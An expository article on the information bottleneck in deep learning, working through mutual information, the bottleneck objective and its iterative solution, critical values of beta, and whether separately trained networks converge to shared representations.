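# The information bottleneck as an explanation of why deep networks learn compressed, shared representations

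## Networks, representations and the argument to be tested

A deep neural network passes an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, through a series of layers to produce a prediction. Each layer consists of many simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number called its activation. The information bottleneck is an objective from information theory, the branch of mathematics used to measure how much one quantity tells us about another. The objective is to find a summary of the input that keeps the information relevant to the prediction and discards the rest. Naftali Tishby of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem introduced it with colleagues in 1999, and Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed it as the goal of deep learning in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015). Some researchers have since argued that training drives networks towards the optimum of this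 objective. If so, the bottleneck might also explain why separately trained networks represent their inputs in similar ways.

### What a layer's representation is

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each neuron responds to the neurons in the previous layer. The weights start at random values, and a training algorithm, usually stochastic gradient descent, adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the prediction error on a set of examples. The target, written Y, is what the network should predict, such as the class label of an image or the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Two networks that start from different random values finish with different weights, even if they were trained on the same data and predict equally well.

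Researchers therefore cannot usefully compare such networks weight by weight, but they can compare their activations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of comparison methods, defines a layer's representation as a table of activations with one row per input and one column per neuron. A layer of 512 neurons that processes 1,000 images yields a table of 1,000 rows and 512 columns. A second network might have 300 neurons in the corresponding layer, and its seventh neuron need not correspond to the first network's seventh neuron. But if both networks process the same images in the same order, each row represents the same image in both tables. Researchers can then check whether images with similar rows in the first table also have similar rows in the second.

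Any comparison of representations has to specify which differences count. The numbering of neurons is arbitrary, so most measures ignore the order of the columns. Many also ignore rotations, which preserve every distance and angle between rows. Researchers disagree about what else to ignore, and Klabunde and colleagues trace the disagreement to two groups. Raghu and colleagues argued for ignoring every invertible linear transformation, because the next linear layer could undo it without affecting the output. Kornblith and colleagues replied that training is not invariant to such transformations, and that in a layer with more neurons than inputs, the rule would treat all full-rank representations (those whose rows are linearly independent) as identical. The bottleneck explanation also needs a definition of when two representations are the same.

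Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, treat a whole layer as a single random variable, T. Its activations vary with the input X, which is drawn at random from the data. The encoder p(t|x) gives the probability of each representation t for an input x, and the decoder p(y|t) gives the probability of each target value y given t. This description leaves out individual neurons, whose interpretation Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby considered practically meaningless.

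### Entropy, mutual information and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Information theory measures the information in an event by how surprising it is. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so an event that is certain carries none and a rare one carries many. Scarlett (2025) notes in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, a set of university lecture notes, that the logarithm is the only function, apart from a change of unit, that falls continuously as p rises, gives zero for certain events and adds up over independent ones.

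Entropy is the average surprise of a random variable:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits.

Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from seeing another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X), the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing X. Suppose a noisy line transmits the result of a fair coin toss and flips it one time in ten. The received bit has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing what was sent leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Mutual information is symmetric and can never exceed the entropy of either variable. A label with ten equally likely values has an entropy of about 3.3 bits, so no representation can hold more than that about the label.

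The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average number of extra bits per symbol needed to store data from P with a code designed for Q. Storing fair coin tosses with a code designed for the nine-in-ten coin takes 0.74 extra bits per toss. The reverse takes 0.53, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Mutual information is the average KL divergence of the distribution of Y after seeing X from its distribution before. On the noisy line, seeing the sent bit changes the odds for the received bit from even to nine-to-one, so the mutual information is also 0.53 bits.

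### Recoding and processing

Almost everything in the bottleneck literature rests on two properties of mutual information. One is that relabelling changes nothing. For any invertible functions ψ and φ,

I(X;Y) = I(ψ(X);φ(Y))

Reordering the neurons of a layer, rotating its activations or stretching them doesn't change I(X;T) or I(T;Y), so these two numbers can describe layers of different widths in different networks. They can also stay the same when the layer changes which inputs are close together. For example, a layer with a single neuron might receive four equally likely pictures, two of cats and two of dogs. In one network the cats produce activations of 1 and 2 and the dogs 9 and 10. In another the cats produce 1 and 9 and the dogs 2 and 10. In both networks the activation identifies the picture exactly, so I(X;T) is 2 bits and I(T;Y), the information about the species, is 1 bit. Yet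 each cat's nearest neighbour is the other cat in the first network and a dog in the second.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby concede that the invariance has a serious drawback. Randomly shuffling the inputs also leaves the mutual information unchanged, so when the input fully determines the label, the mutual information is the same whether the rule linking them is simple or close to random. They address this by making the rule slightly noisy, with more uncertainty about the label for inputs near the boundary between classes.

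The other property is the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, a situation that mathematicians write as the Markov chain X → Y → Z, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The proof takes one line. Someone who knows both Y and Z cannot be more uncertain about X than someone who knows only Z, and once Y is known, Z adds nothing. If the bit from the noisy line passes through a second identical line, the chance of an overall flip rises to 18 per cent and the mutual information with the original toss falls from 0.53 to 0.32 bits. Processing the final bit cannot recover the lost information.

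In a network where each layer receives input only from the layer before it, the layers form such a chain, from X through T₁, T₂ and so on to the prediction. Information about the input X and the target Y therefore cannot increase from one layer to the next. Tishby and Zaslavsky concluded that later layers cannot recover information about Y that an earlier layer has lost. A good layer therefore has to discard information about X selectively, keeping what helps predict Y.

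### Sufficient and minimal sufficient statistics

Since the 1920s, statisticians have called a summary S(X) a sufficient statistic for Y if it loses no information about Y, that is, if I(S(X);Y) = I(X;Y). Suppose someone picks either a fair coin or the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and tosses it ten times. X is the sequence of results, and Y is which coin was picked. There are 1,024 possible sequences and only 11 possible values for the number of heads. The number of heads still carries exactly as much information about the coin as the full sequence does, because the order of the heads and tails adds nothing further.

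The full sequence is also a sufficient statistic, and so is the number of heads together with the result of the first toss, but both include information that is not needed for Y. A minimal sufficient statistic can be computed from every other sufficient statistic, so it is the coarsest summary that loses no information about Y. In the example, it is the number of heads. By the data processing inequality, it also has the smallest mutual information with X of all sufficient statistics. The classification task that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby gave their networks has the same structure. A symmetry in the rule sorts the 4,096 possible inputs into 64 groups, and only the group matters for the label.

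For discrete variables, a minimal sufficient statistic always exists and can be built by merging all inputs that have the same p(y|x), meaning the same probabilities for the target. But in realistic data nearly every input may have slightly different probabilities, which leaves nothing to merge. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby write that exact minimal sufficient statistics exist only for very special distributions. It would be more precise to say that only special distributions have a sufficient statistic that stays small as the data grow. The strict concept is therefore of little use for images or text. The information bottleneck relaxes it by allowing the encoder to be random and T to lose some of the information about Y, and a number β sets the weight given to prediction relative to compression.

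### The observation and the proposed explanation

Separately trained networks often arrange the same inputs in similar ways. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) review evidence of such similarities between networks that differ in random initialization, width or architecture, and even between vision and language models, but say that nobody fully knows how far the tendency extends. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) report that networks agree much more on which inputs are related than on the exact distances between them.

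A common task does not by itself account for this, since, as Klabunde and colleagues point out, two models can give similar outputs from dissimilar representations. The explanation by way of the information bottleneck needs four premises:

1. The data alone fix one optimal trade-off between compression and prediction.
2. Training takes the layers of a network to that optimum.
3. Different networks reach the same point on it.
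4. Being at the same point means having the same representation.

The argument combines work by several authors, and no single paper contains all of it. If any premise is false, the argument fails, though networks may still resemble each other for some other reason.

The claim that the data fix the optimum comes from Tishby and Zaslavsky. Each amount of information about the input allows a maximum amount of information about the target, and these maxima trace a curve in the information plane, the graph of I(T;Y) against I(X;T). The curve depends only on the joint distribution p(X,Y), not on the network. The same is true of its critical points, the values of β at which the best representation changes form, for instance by splitting one cluster of inputs into two. Tishby and Zaslavsky call these "independent of any modeling assumptions". However, the data fix an entire curve, with a different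 point for each β, which is why the argument needs the third premise.

The same two researchers saw no reason to believe that the training algorithms of 2015 would reach the best point attainable from a finite sample, and expected them only to move towards it. Two years later, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that the layers of small trained networks lie on the curve or very close to it. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model with seven billion parameters similarly approaches the optimum during training. Simon and colleagues think a picture of this kind is likely to hold, but consider it an open question how architecture and training would produce the compression.

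The most direct source for the claim that different networks reach the same point is Conklin and colleagues' comparison of finished language models from several families. They write that the models all approach the same point, which suggests to them a similar information structure, but that each model compresses differently. Both statements can be true only if models at the same point can differ in the information they contain. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had earlier expected training to slow down near the critical points and the layers to settle there. Since the data determine where those points are, different networks would have the same few stopping places, which could explain why they end up at the same point.

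The last premise has the least support. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby call two representations equivalent if an invertible recoding turns one into the other, and equivalent representations share a point in the plane. The explanation depends on the converse, that networks at the same point have equivalent representations, but they also observe that one path through the plane corresponds to many different networks, possibly with very different architectures. Even equivalent representations may be less alike than the ones researchers observe. The representations in the two cat-and-dog networks are invertible recodings of each other, so they have the same coordinates, but they place different inputs near each other. They do not refute the premise, because both keep the identity of each picture when the species would be enough, and so do not lie on the optimal curve. A defender of the explanation would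 still have to show that networks on the curve differ only by recodings that keep neighbouring inputs close together.

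## The information bottleneck objective and its solutions

### What the objective asks for

In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) set out to define relevant information. Information theory measures how many bits a signal carries, regardless of which ones matter to the receiver. A recording of speech takes far more bits than a transcript, but the extra bits are useless to someone who only wants the words. Tishby et al. use a second variable, Y, to determine what is relevant. If Y is the transcript, the relevant information in the recording X is whatever X tells us about the words. If Y is the speaker's identity, other features of the same recording become relevant.

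The task is then to find a representation T, computed from X alone, that holds few bits about X and many about Y. No single balance between the two is right in general. Tishby and colleagues therefore gave prediction a weight β and looked for the encoder p(t|x) that minimizes

L = I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

At β = 0 only compression counts, so a constant T is optimal. As β grows, the best T becomes more detailed. One can also minimize I(X;T) while requiring T to keep a fixed amount of information about Y. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, trace nearly the same problem back to a 1975 paper by Witsenhausen and Wyner, who used it to simplify a proof in information theory.

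Suppose that X is one of four equally likely pictures, two of cats and two of dogs, and that Y is the label from an annotator who gets one picture in ten wrong. The probability of the label "cat" is then 0.9 for each cat picture and 0.1 for each dog picture. As with the noisy line that flips one bit in ten, I(X;Y) is 0.531 bits. Four possible encoders compare as follows:

| Representation T | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | L at β = 1.81 |
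|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The exact picture | 2 | 0.531 | 1.04 |
| The species | 1 | 0.531 | 0.04 |
| The species, flipped at random one time in ten | 0.531 | 0.320 | −0.05 |

The species is the minimal sufficient statistic. It contains one bit less information than the exact picture and loses nothing about the label. Yet at β = 1.81 the noisy version of the species has a lower L. The random flips remove 0.469 bits of information about the picture, which lowers L by 0.469, and 0.211 bits about the label, which raises L by only 1.81 × 0.211 ≈ 0.38.

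The noisy species loses some information about Y and has a random encoder. The bottleneck allows both, while the search for a minimal sufficient statistic allows neither. Randomness can matter even in a tiny problem. At β = 1.81, no deterministic grouping of the four pictures achieves an L below 0, the value for a representation that keeps no information.

### Rate–distortion theory with a penalty taken from the data

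The objective generalizes rate–distortion theory, Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression. There, the user chooses a distortion function d(x,t), which is a penalty for representing x by t. For images, it might be the squared error in each pixel's brightness. The theory gives the smallest I(X;T) that keeps the average penalty below a chosen limit. But Tishby and colleagues objected that choosing a penalty amounts to choosing which features matter, which people often don't know. For example, choosing the correct penalty for speech requires knowing which parts of the sound a listener uses.

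In the bottleneck, the penalty follows from the joint distribution of X and Y. Minimizing L leads to

d(x,t) = D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))

This is the KL divergence between the prediction from the input and the prediction from its representation. With the noisy species encoder, a representation of "cat" makes the label "cat" 82 per cent likely. The penalty for a cat picture is 0.036 bits when the encoder represents it correctly and 1.786 bits when the encoder flips it. The average penalty is 0.211 bits, which equals the information about the label that T loses.

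For every encoder, the average penalty equals I(X;Y) − I(T;Y). Since the data fix I(X;Y), minimizing L is the same as minimizing I(X;T) plus β times the average penalty. In the classical theory, the penalties are known in advance, but in the bottleneck they change with the encoder because p(y|t) depends on it.

Goldfeld and Polyanskiy also describe a communication problem whose solution is the bottleneck. A sender sees only X, a noisy version of Y, and transmits a compressed message. The receiver assigns a probability to each possible value of Y and incurs a loss of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it assigned to the true value. For long sequences, the bottleneck optimum gives the fewest bits per symbol that keep the average loss below a set limit. The objective therefore has a meaning in coding theory, apart from any claim about neural networks.

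### The three self-consistent equations

At a minimum of L, a small change to the encoder makes no difference to first order. Tishby and colleagues differentiated L with respect to p(t|x), while requiring the probabilities for each input to add up to 1. The result is that

log₂(p(t|x)/p(t)) + β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))

has the same value for every t that represents a given x. Rearranging gives the encoder equation, and the other two equations follow from the rules of probability:

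- **Encoder:** p(t|x) = p(t) 2^(−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))) / Z(x,β)
- **Decoder:** p(y|t) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x|t)
- **Marginal:** p(t) = Σₓ p(t|x) p(x)

The encoder equation makes an input more likely to receive a representation that is common and that predicts nearly the same target as the input does. The probability falls exponentially with the penalty, and faster when β is larger. Z(x,β) makes the probabilities for x add up to 1. The original paper uses natural logarithms, so e replaces the 2 there. In the decoder equation, the prediction from t is the average of the predictions from the inputs that t represents, weighted by how often each input occurs among them. The marginal equation gives the overall frequency of t.

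The equations are called self-consistent because each distribution depends on the others. The noisy species encoder satisfies them at β = 1.811. For a cat picture, the penalties for the two representations differ by 1.750 bits. Multiplying by β gives 3.17, and 2 to the power of 3.17 is 9. The encoder equation therefore gives odds of nine to one for the correct species, which matches the one-in-ten flip rate used to compute the penalties.

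Satisfying the equations does not prove that an encoder is the best one. For this example, however, Agmon (2023), in *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation*, gives an exact solution, using results by Wyner and Ziv and by Witsenhausen and Wyner. If α is the annotator's error rate, δ the encoder's flip rate and ε = α(1−δ) + δ(1−α) the combined error rate, the optimal encoder satisfies

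β (1−2α) log((1−ε)/ε) = log((1−δ)/δ)

With α and δ both equal to 0.1, ε is 0.18 and β is 1.811.

Agmon's solution can treat each species as a single input because the encoder equation depends on x only through p(y|x), and so treats the two cat pictures identically. *On the Information Bottleneck for Ergodic Finite-State Markov Chains* (2026) proves the same point directly for a similar problem with four inputs in two matching pairs. If an encoder treats the members of a pair differently, replacing its probabilities for both with their average leaves the frequencies and predictions of the representations unchanged, so I(T;Y) stays the same. But T becomes at least as random given X, so I(X;T) cannot rise.

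### The iterative algorithm

Tishby and colleagues turned the equations into an algorithm, a variant of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm from rate–distortion theory. It needs the joint distribution of X and Y, a value of β, a number of possible values for T and a starting encoder. It then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the frequency p(t) of each representation from the current encoder.
2. Use Bayes' rule, p(x|t) = p(t|x) p(x)/p(t), to find which inputs each representation stands for.
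3. Average their target probabilities to obtain p(y|t).
4. Compute the KL divergence between p(y|x) and p(y|t) for every input and representation.
5. Put these divergences into the encoder equation to obtain a new encoder.
6. Return to the first step, and stop when the encoder no longer changes.

For the four pictures, let T have two values, a and b, and set β to 1.811. A starting encoder might assign a with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6 to the cats and 0.4 and 0.3 to the dogs. The two values of T are then equally likely, and the probability of the label "cat" is 0.62 given a and 0.38 given b. For a cat picture, the divergences are 0.29 bits for a and 0.86 bits for b. The new encoder assigns a with probability 0.67 to both cats and 0.33 to both dogs, so one round removes the difference within each pair. The probability of a for the cats rises to 0.69 after the second round, 0.86 after ten and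 0.90 after twenty, where it settles.

Each update minimizes the same quantity, I(X;T) plus β times the average penalty, with the other distributions held fixed. The algorithm converges because this quantity never rises and can't fall below zero. But the quantity is convex only in each distribution separately, so the algorithm may stop at a solution that is not the best. For example, if the starting encoder assigns representation a to every picture with probability 0.5, both representations predict the same label probabilities, and the updates leave the encoder unchanged. This useless encoder satisfies the three equations at every β.

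One common remedy is to start with a small β and raise it gradually, using each solution as the starting point for the next. *Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2013) describes a version that makes two slightly different copies of each value of T and runs the updates. The procedure keeps both copies if they move apart, and treats the value as unsplit if they become identical again. The method is a heuristic and is not guaranteed to find the global optimum.

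A more serious limitation is that the algorithm needs the full joint distribution, which is unknown for photographs or text. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy write that solving the problem for complicated distributions seems impossible, even numerically. Researchers who compare a network with the optimum on realistic data therefore have to approximate the optimum.

### The information curve

The information curve is the upper boundary of the positions that encoders can reach in the information plane. Agmon's formula gives the following points on it for the four pictures:

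| β | Flip rate of the best encoder | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 or less | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.60 | 30% | 0.119 | 0.075 |
| 1.66 | 20% | 0.278 | 0.173 |
| 1.81 | 10% | 0.531 | 0.320 |
| 2.72 | 1% | 0.919 | 0.506 |
| Infinite | 0% | 1 | 0.531 |

The curve rises from the origin and reaches its maximum height at 1 bit, where the encoder keeps exactly the species. In this example, the minimal sufficient statistic is optimal only as β goes to infinity, because at any finite β a small amount of noise lowers L. An encoder that copies the picture is at the same height but 1 bit further to the right. An encoder that groups each cat with a dog also keeps 1 bit, but that bit gives no information about the label, so the encoder lies on the horizontal axis.

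The slope of the curve at each point is 1/β. At the optimum, a small change in the encoder leaves L the same, so any increase in I(X;T) must equal β times the increase in I(T;Y). At β = 1.81 the slope is 0.55, so extra information about the picture adds information about the label at a rate of 0.55 bits per bit. The rate falls from 0.64 at the origin to zero at the right-hand end.

The data processing inequality keeps I(T;Y) at or below I(X;T), so the curve's slope can never exceed 1, and Tishby and colleagues were wrong to write that it is infinite at the origin. The finite slope creates a threshold for β, below which the best representation is empty.

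### Critical values of β

If β is 1 or less, L cannot be negative, since T never holds more information about Y than about X. Keeping nothing is then optimal, because it gives L = 0. Above 1, whether keeping some information can make L negative depends on the data. In *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) showed that the threshold value of β is the inverse of the curve's greatest slope, which for a concave curve is the slope at the origin.

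In the picture example, the threshold is 1/0.64, or 1.5625. A very noisy encoder, with a flip rate just below 50 per cent, gains 0.64 bits about the label for each bit about the picture, so it improves the objective only if β exceeds 1.5625. Agmon's solution gives the threshold as 1/(1−2α)², which is the same number when α = 0.1. A formula by Wu and colleagues for noisy labels also gives this value, although in general it gives only an upper limit on the threshold. With β set to 1.5, the iterative algorithm drifts from the earlier starting encoder back to probabilities of 0.5 and no longer distinguishes the species.

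Noisier labels raise the threshold. Wu and colleagues trained networks on an approximation of the bottleneck objective to tell handwritten zeros from ones, after flipping 20 per cent of the labels. The networks did no better than guessing until β reached about 3.25, above which their accuracy rose sharply. The formula for an ideal encoder gives a threshold of 2.78 at this noise level. In related experiments, networks with fewer neurons needed a larger β to start learning. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 20 per cent label noise, the lowest β at which a network beat chance was 1.048, and the predicted threshold was 1.0483. These results support the theory of the objective, but they do not show that ordinary training follows it, because these networks were trained to minimize that objective.

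The threshold is the first critical value of β. At each critical value, the best representation gains a new distinction. For the four pictures the first is also the last, because the members of each pair have identical label probabilities, so there is no reason to separate them. If the annotator recognized one cat 90 per cent of the time and the other only 80 per cent, a large enough β would separate the two cats as well. Which distinction comes first depends on the data. Wu and colleagues found that large groups of inputs with confident and comparatively rare labels lower the threshold most. For all ten handwritten digits, they found that the first distinction separated most of the 1s from the rest.

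Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, extended the analysis to later critical values and linked each one to the strongest correlation between X and Y that remains after accounting for the current representation. When X and Y are jointly Gaussian, every critical value has an exact formula. The optimal T is then a set of weighted sums of the input's components, plus noise. If λ is the share of a sum's variance that remains once Y is known, that sum enters the representation at β = 1/(1−λ). Goldfeld and Polyanskiy plot a case with λ equal to 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so the critical values are 1.11, 2, 3.33 and 10. The number of dimensions jumps at each critical value, while the two mutual informations change smoothly. A representation that can't add the next dimension leaves the optimal curve and follows a lower one that levels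 off sooner.

The iterative algorithm also becomes slow near these points. *The Dual Information Bottleneck* (2020) gives the convergence time for a two-valued target as proportional to 1/(1−βλ₂), where λ₂ is an eigenvalue of a matrix computed from the data and the current representation. For the four pictures, λ₂ is 0.64, so raising β from 1.5 to 1.55 makes convergence about five times slower. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby expect training to slow down near critical points too, but this needs separate evidence because gradient descent on a network's weights takes different steps from the iterative algorithm.

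### Layers as a chain of representations

Tishby and Zaslavsky applied this theory to deep networks in 2015. With T₀ standing for the input X at the start of the chain of layers T₁, T₂ and so on, they proposed to judge layer i by

I(Tᵢ₋₁;Tᵢ) + β I(Y;Tᵢ₋₁|Tᵢ)

The first term is the information the layer keeps about the previous layer. The second is the information about the target that the previous layer contained and this one lacks. A good layer makes the sum small for some β. This criterion can be used to score every hidden layer, whereas ordinary measures of prediction error apply only to the network's output.

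Tishby and Zaslavsky expected deeper layers to correspond to smaller values of β, so the layers of a trained network would form a path in the information plane from detailed representations to simpler ones. For the four pictures, a first layer might hold the exact picture, a second the species, and a third the species with random flips. The information about the picture would fall from 2 bits to 1 and then to 0.531. Assigning each layer its own β assumes that every β picks out a different point on the curve, which is false when the input fully determines the label. The path they drew for a typical network was hypothetical, and their paper contains no measurements of trained networks.

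Tishby and Zaslavsky also argued that compression helps a network generalize, or predict well on new examples. An earlier result bounds the error in estimating I(T;Y) from n training examples by a quantity of order K|Y|/√n, where K is the number of values T can take and |Y| is the number of target values. They replaced K with 2^I(X;T), so each extra bit about the input doubles the bound, and offsetting that takes four times as many examples. A very detailed representation may therefore look informative on the training data but predict poorly on new examples. The best point under this worst-case bound keeps fewer bits, and it shifts towards more detail as the training data grow. They proposed two measures of a network's distance from that point: a generalization gap, for information about Y that the output lost but could have kept, and a complexity gap, for unnecessary information about X.

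Tishby and Zaslavsky's most speculative idea linked the number of layers to the critical values of β. A single neuron can separate classes only with a flat boundary, which is enough if its inputs are independent within each class. Where correlations between the inputs matter, the network needs another layer to transform the inputs first. Tishby and Zaslavsky argued that the same correlations determine the critical values of β, and conjectured that the best position for each layer is just past a critical value. If so, the data would determine much of a good network's architecture.

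None of this implies that training finds these positions. Tishby and Zaslavsky did not expect existing algorithms to reach the optimal point, so they called for new ones based on the bottleneck conditions. They added that layers would need random mappings to get closer to the curve. With the four pictures, for example, a deterministic encoder can reach the curve only at its ends, by keeping nothing or the exact species, and it needs noise to reach any point in between.

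## Whether all networks face the same optimum

The first premise is that the data alone fix one optimal trade-off between compression and prediction. The information curve satisfies this premise because it depends only on p(X,Y), so networks with the same inputs and target share it, whatever their design. The shared curve can explain shared representations only if optimal networks at the same point on it also have the same encoder, at least up to relabelling.

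### Why optimal encoders should agree

The case is clearest at the right-hand end of the curve, where the best representation is a minimal sufficient statistic. Suppose S and T are minimal sufficient statistics for the same target. Each can be computed from any other sufficient statistic, so T = f(S) and S = g(T) for some functions f and g. Then g(f(s)) = s for every value s that occurs, so f is one-to-one, and S and T differ only in how their values are labelled. If one network represents cats by 0 and dogs by 1, and another represents them by 7 and −3, then f sends 0 to 7 and 1 to −3. The proof does not depend on how either network computes its representation.

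Elsewhere on the curve, the best encoder is usually random, and the argument relies on the encoder equation, in which x appears only through p(y|x). Goldfeld and Polyanskiy rewrite the problem by replacing each input with its list of target probabilities, Π₁, and each representation with the probabilities it predicts, Π₂. The task is then to minimize I(Π₁;Π₂) while keeping the average KL divergence of Π₁ from Π₂ below a limit. The inputs themselves no longer appear in the problem, so a collection of photographs and a collection of sound recordings would have the same curve if each list of label probabilities occurred equally often in both.

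*What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (Tavakoli and Bose, 2026) proves a matching result for the iterative algorithm. If F(X) is any sufficient statistic, then after one update the encoder depends on x only through F(x). In the example with four pictures, one update removed the difference between the two cats, and the theorem shows that one update removes such differences in every finite problem.

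### The Gaussian case

When X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the optimum has an exact formula, which Chechik and colleagues published in 2005. The best representation is T = A(β)X + ξ, where A(β) is a matrix and ξ is Gaussian noise. Tavakoli and Bose write the matrix as a product, A(β) = D(β)W. Each row of W defines a weighted sum of the input's components, and these sums are the ones that correlate most strongly with Y. The rows of W are called directions, and they depend on the covariances of the data but not on β. The diagonal matrix D(β) multiplies each sum by a gain αᵢ, where

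αᵢ² = (βρᵢ² − 1)/(1 − ρᵢ²) if β > 1/ρᵢ², and αᵢ = 0 otherwise.

Here ρᵢ is the correlation between the i-th sum and the weighted sum of Y's components that matches it best. Suppose there are two such sums, with ρ² equal to 0.9 and 0.5. At β = 1.5, the squared gains are 3.5 and 0, so T contains only the first sum. At β = 4, they are 26 and 2, so T contains both.

Even at a fixed β, these formulas determine T only up to an invertible linear map. Multiplying T by an invertible matrix transforms the signal and the noise together, so it doesn't change T's mutual information with either the input or the target. One optimal network might store the two weighted sums in separate neurons, while another stores their total and their difference. Both networks contain the same two directions, with the same ratio of signal to noise in each. Raghu and colleagues recommended similarity measures that are invariant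 to invertible linear transformations, and such a measure would count the two networks as identical.

### Tishby's universality claim and its condition

In *The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, an abstract for a 2018 physics meeting, Tishby made a much broader claim, that large networks trained by stochastic gradient descent reach, layer by layer, an optimal trade-off between accuracy and the number of training examples needed. He called this trade-off "universal (architecture independent)", but did not call the representation universal. His claim combines the first premise with the second, that training takes the layers to the optimum. He limited it to problems that are successively refinable.

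This condition comes from rate–distortion theory. *An Information-Theoretic Justification for Model Pruning* (2021) credits it to Koshelev in 1980 and to Equitz and Cover in 1991. Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023), in *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*, define it for the bottleneck. A problem is successively refinable if one can always turn an optimal coarse representation into an optimal finer one by adding information, without discarding any. Equivalently, one can compute the coarse representation from the finer one alone.

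A layered network needs this property because each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. In the four-picture problem, a first layer might hold the species with a flip rate of 1 per cent, which is optimal at β = 2.72. If the next layer flips that result 9.2 per cent of the time, the combined flip rate is 10 per cent, which is optimal at β = 1.81. If a problem is not refinable, the layers in some sequences cannot all be optimal. Which layers are not optimal could then depend on the network's architecture, such as the number and width of its layers.

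Charvin and colleagues prove that the condition holds for jointly Gaussian variables, for targets that are a function of the input, and, with two stages, for problems where X and Y each have two values. It often failed in problems with three inputs and three labels whose probabilities they chose at random. To explain the failures, they plot each value t of the representation as a point in a triangle, with its position given by the distribution over inputs, p(x|t). A finer representation can reproduce a coarser one only if the coarser one's points lie inside the shape spanned by the finer one's points. While T has two values, that shape is a line segment. As β grows, the two points usually move along slightly curved paths, so their earlier positions are not on the later segment. When a third value appears, the segment widens into a triangle, which may contain the earlier points.

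The failures were small, however. Charvin and colleagues found that the coarse representation contained some information about X that the finer one lacked, but the amount was typically 10 to 100 times smaller than the total information processed. These examples had only a handful of inputs and labels, but if the result also holds for larger problems, Tishby's condition may be close to true in practice. The condition can fail completely if the layers have different targets. *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (2017) gives the example of an input made of two independent parts, with one layer meant to capture the first part and another the second. An optimal representation of either part contains no information about the other. Ordinary training doesn't create this situation, because all the layers are trained for the same final prediction.

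### Networks at different values of β

Two optimal networks may be at different points on the curve they share. In the Gaussian example, the network at β = 1.5 keeps 1.08 bits about the input and the one at β = 4 keeps 3.17 bits, so no invertible recoding can turn one into the other. But the second network also encodes the direction that the first encodes. In any successively refinable problem, one can obtain the coarser representation by adding noise to the finer one or merging its values. Networks at different β would then partly resemble each other, because one would contain all the information in the other.

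Tavakoli and Bose go further and prove that a single sufficient representation can serve every β, because a small compressor placed after it can reach any point on the curve. To test this on four datasets of small images, they trained an image network without any compression, froze it, and then fitted a compressor and a decoder for each of eight values of β. Average accuracy was 65.6 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent for networks trained separately at each β on an approximation of the bottleneck objective. Most of the advantage came at strong compression, where the separately trained networks collapsed, so the comparison partly reflects how hard those networks are to train.

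The theorem is a weak reply to the problem of different β, because an exact copy of the input is also a sufficient representation and can also be used for every β. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that two networks at different β have learned the same features.

### Local optima and ties

The iterative algorithm can stop at an encoder that is only locally optimal, especially at intermediate β, according to *Stable and Convexified Information Bottleneck Optimization via Symbolic Continuation and Entropy-Regularized Trajectories* (2025). Raising β gradually does not always prevent this. When Charvin and colleagues did so, the algorithm sometimes followed an inferior branch after β passed a critical value. It avoided the inferior branch when they started from an exact copy of the input and lowered β instead.

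Local optima cast doubt on the claim that training reaches the global optimum, but they don't imply that there is more than one global optimum. Agmon proves that for each β the optimal encoders form a convex set, if each value of T is identified by the target probabilities it predicts. Any mixture of two optimal encoders is then also optimal, so there is either a single optimal encoder or a continuous family of them.

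Some of the remaining freedom is trivial. An encoder could split the value "cat" into "cat, heads" and "cat, tails" by a coin toss independent of the picture. Both mutual informations stay the same, but the new representation is not an invertible recoding of the old one. Agmon removes such cases by merging values that predict the same target probabilities and deleting values that never occur. Agmon conjectures that, after this reduction, solutions are locally unique except at critical values of β. The conjecture agrees with Agmon's numerical experience but has no proof yet.

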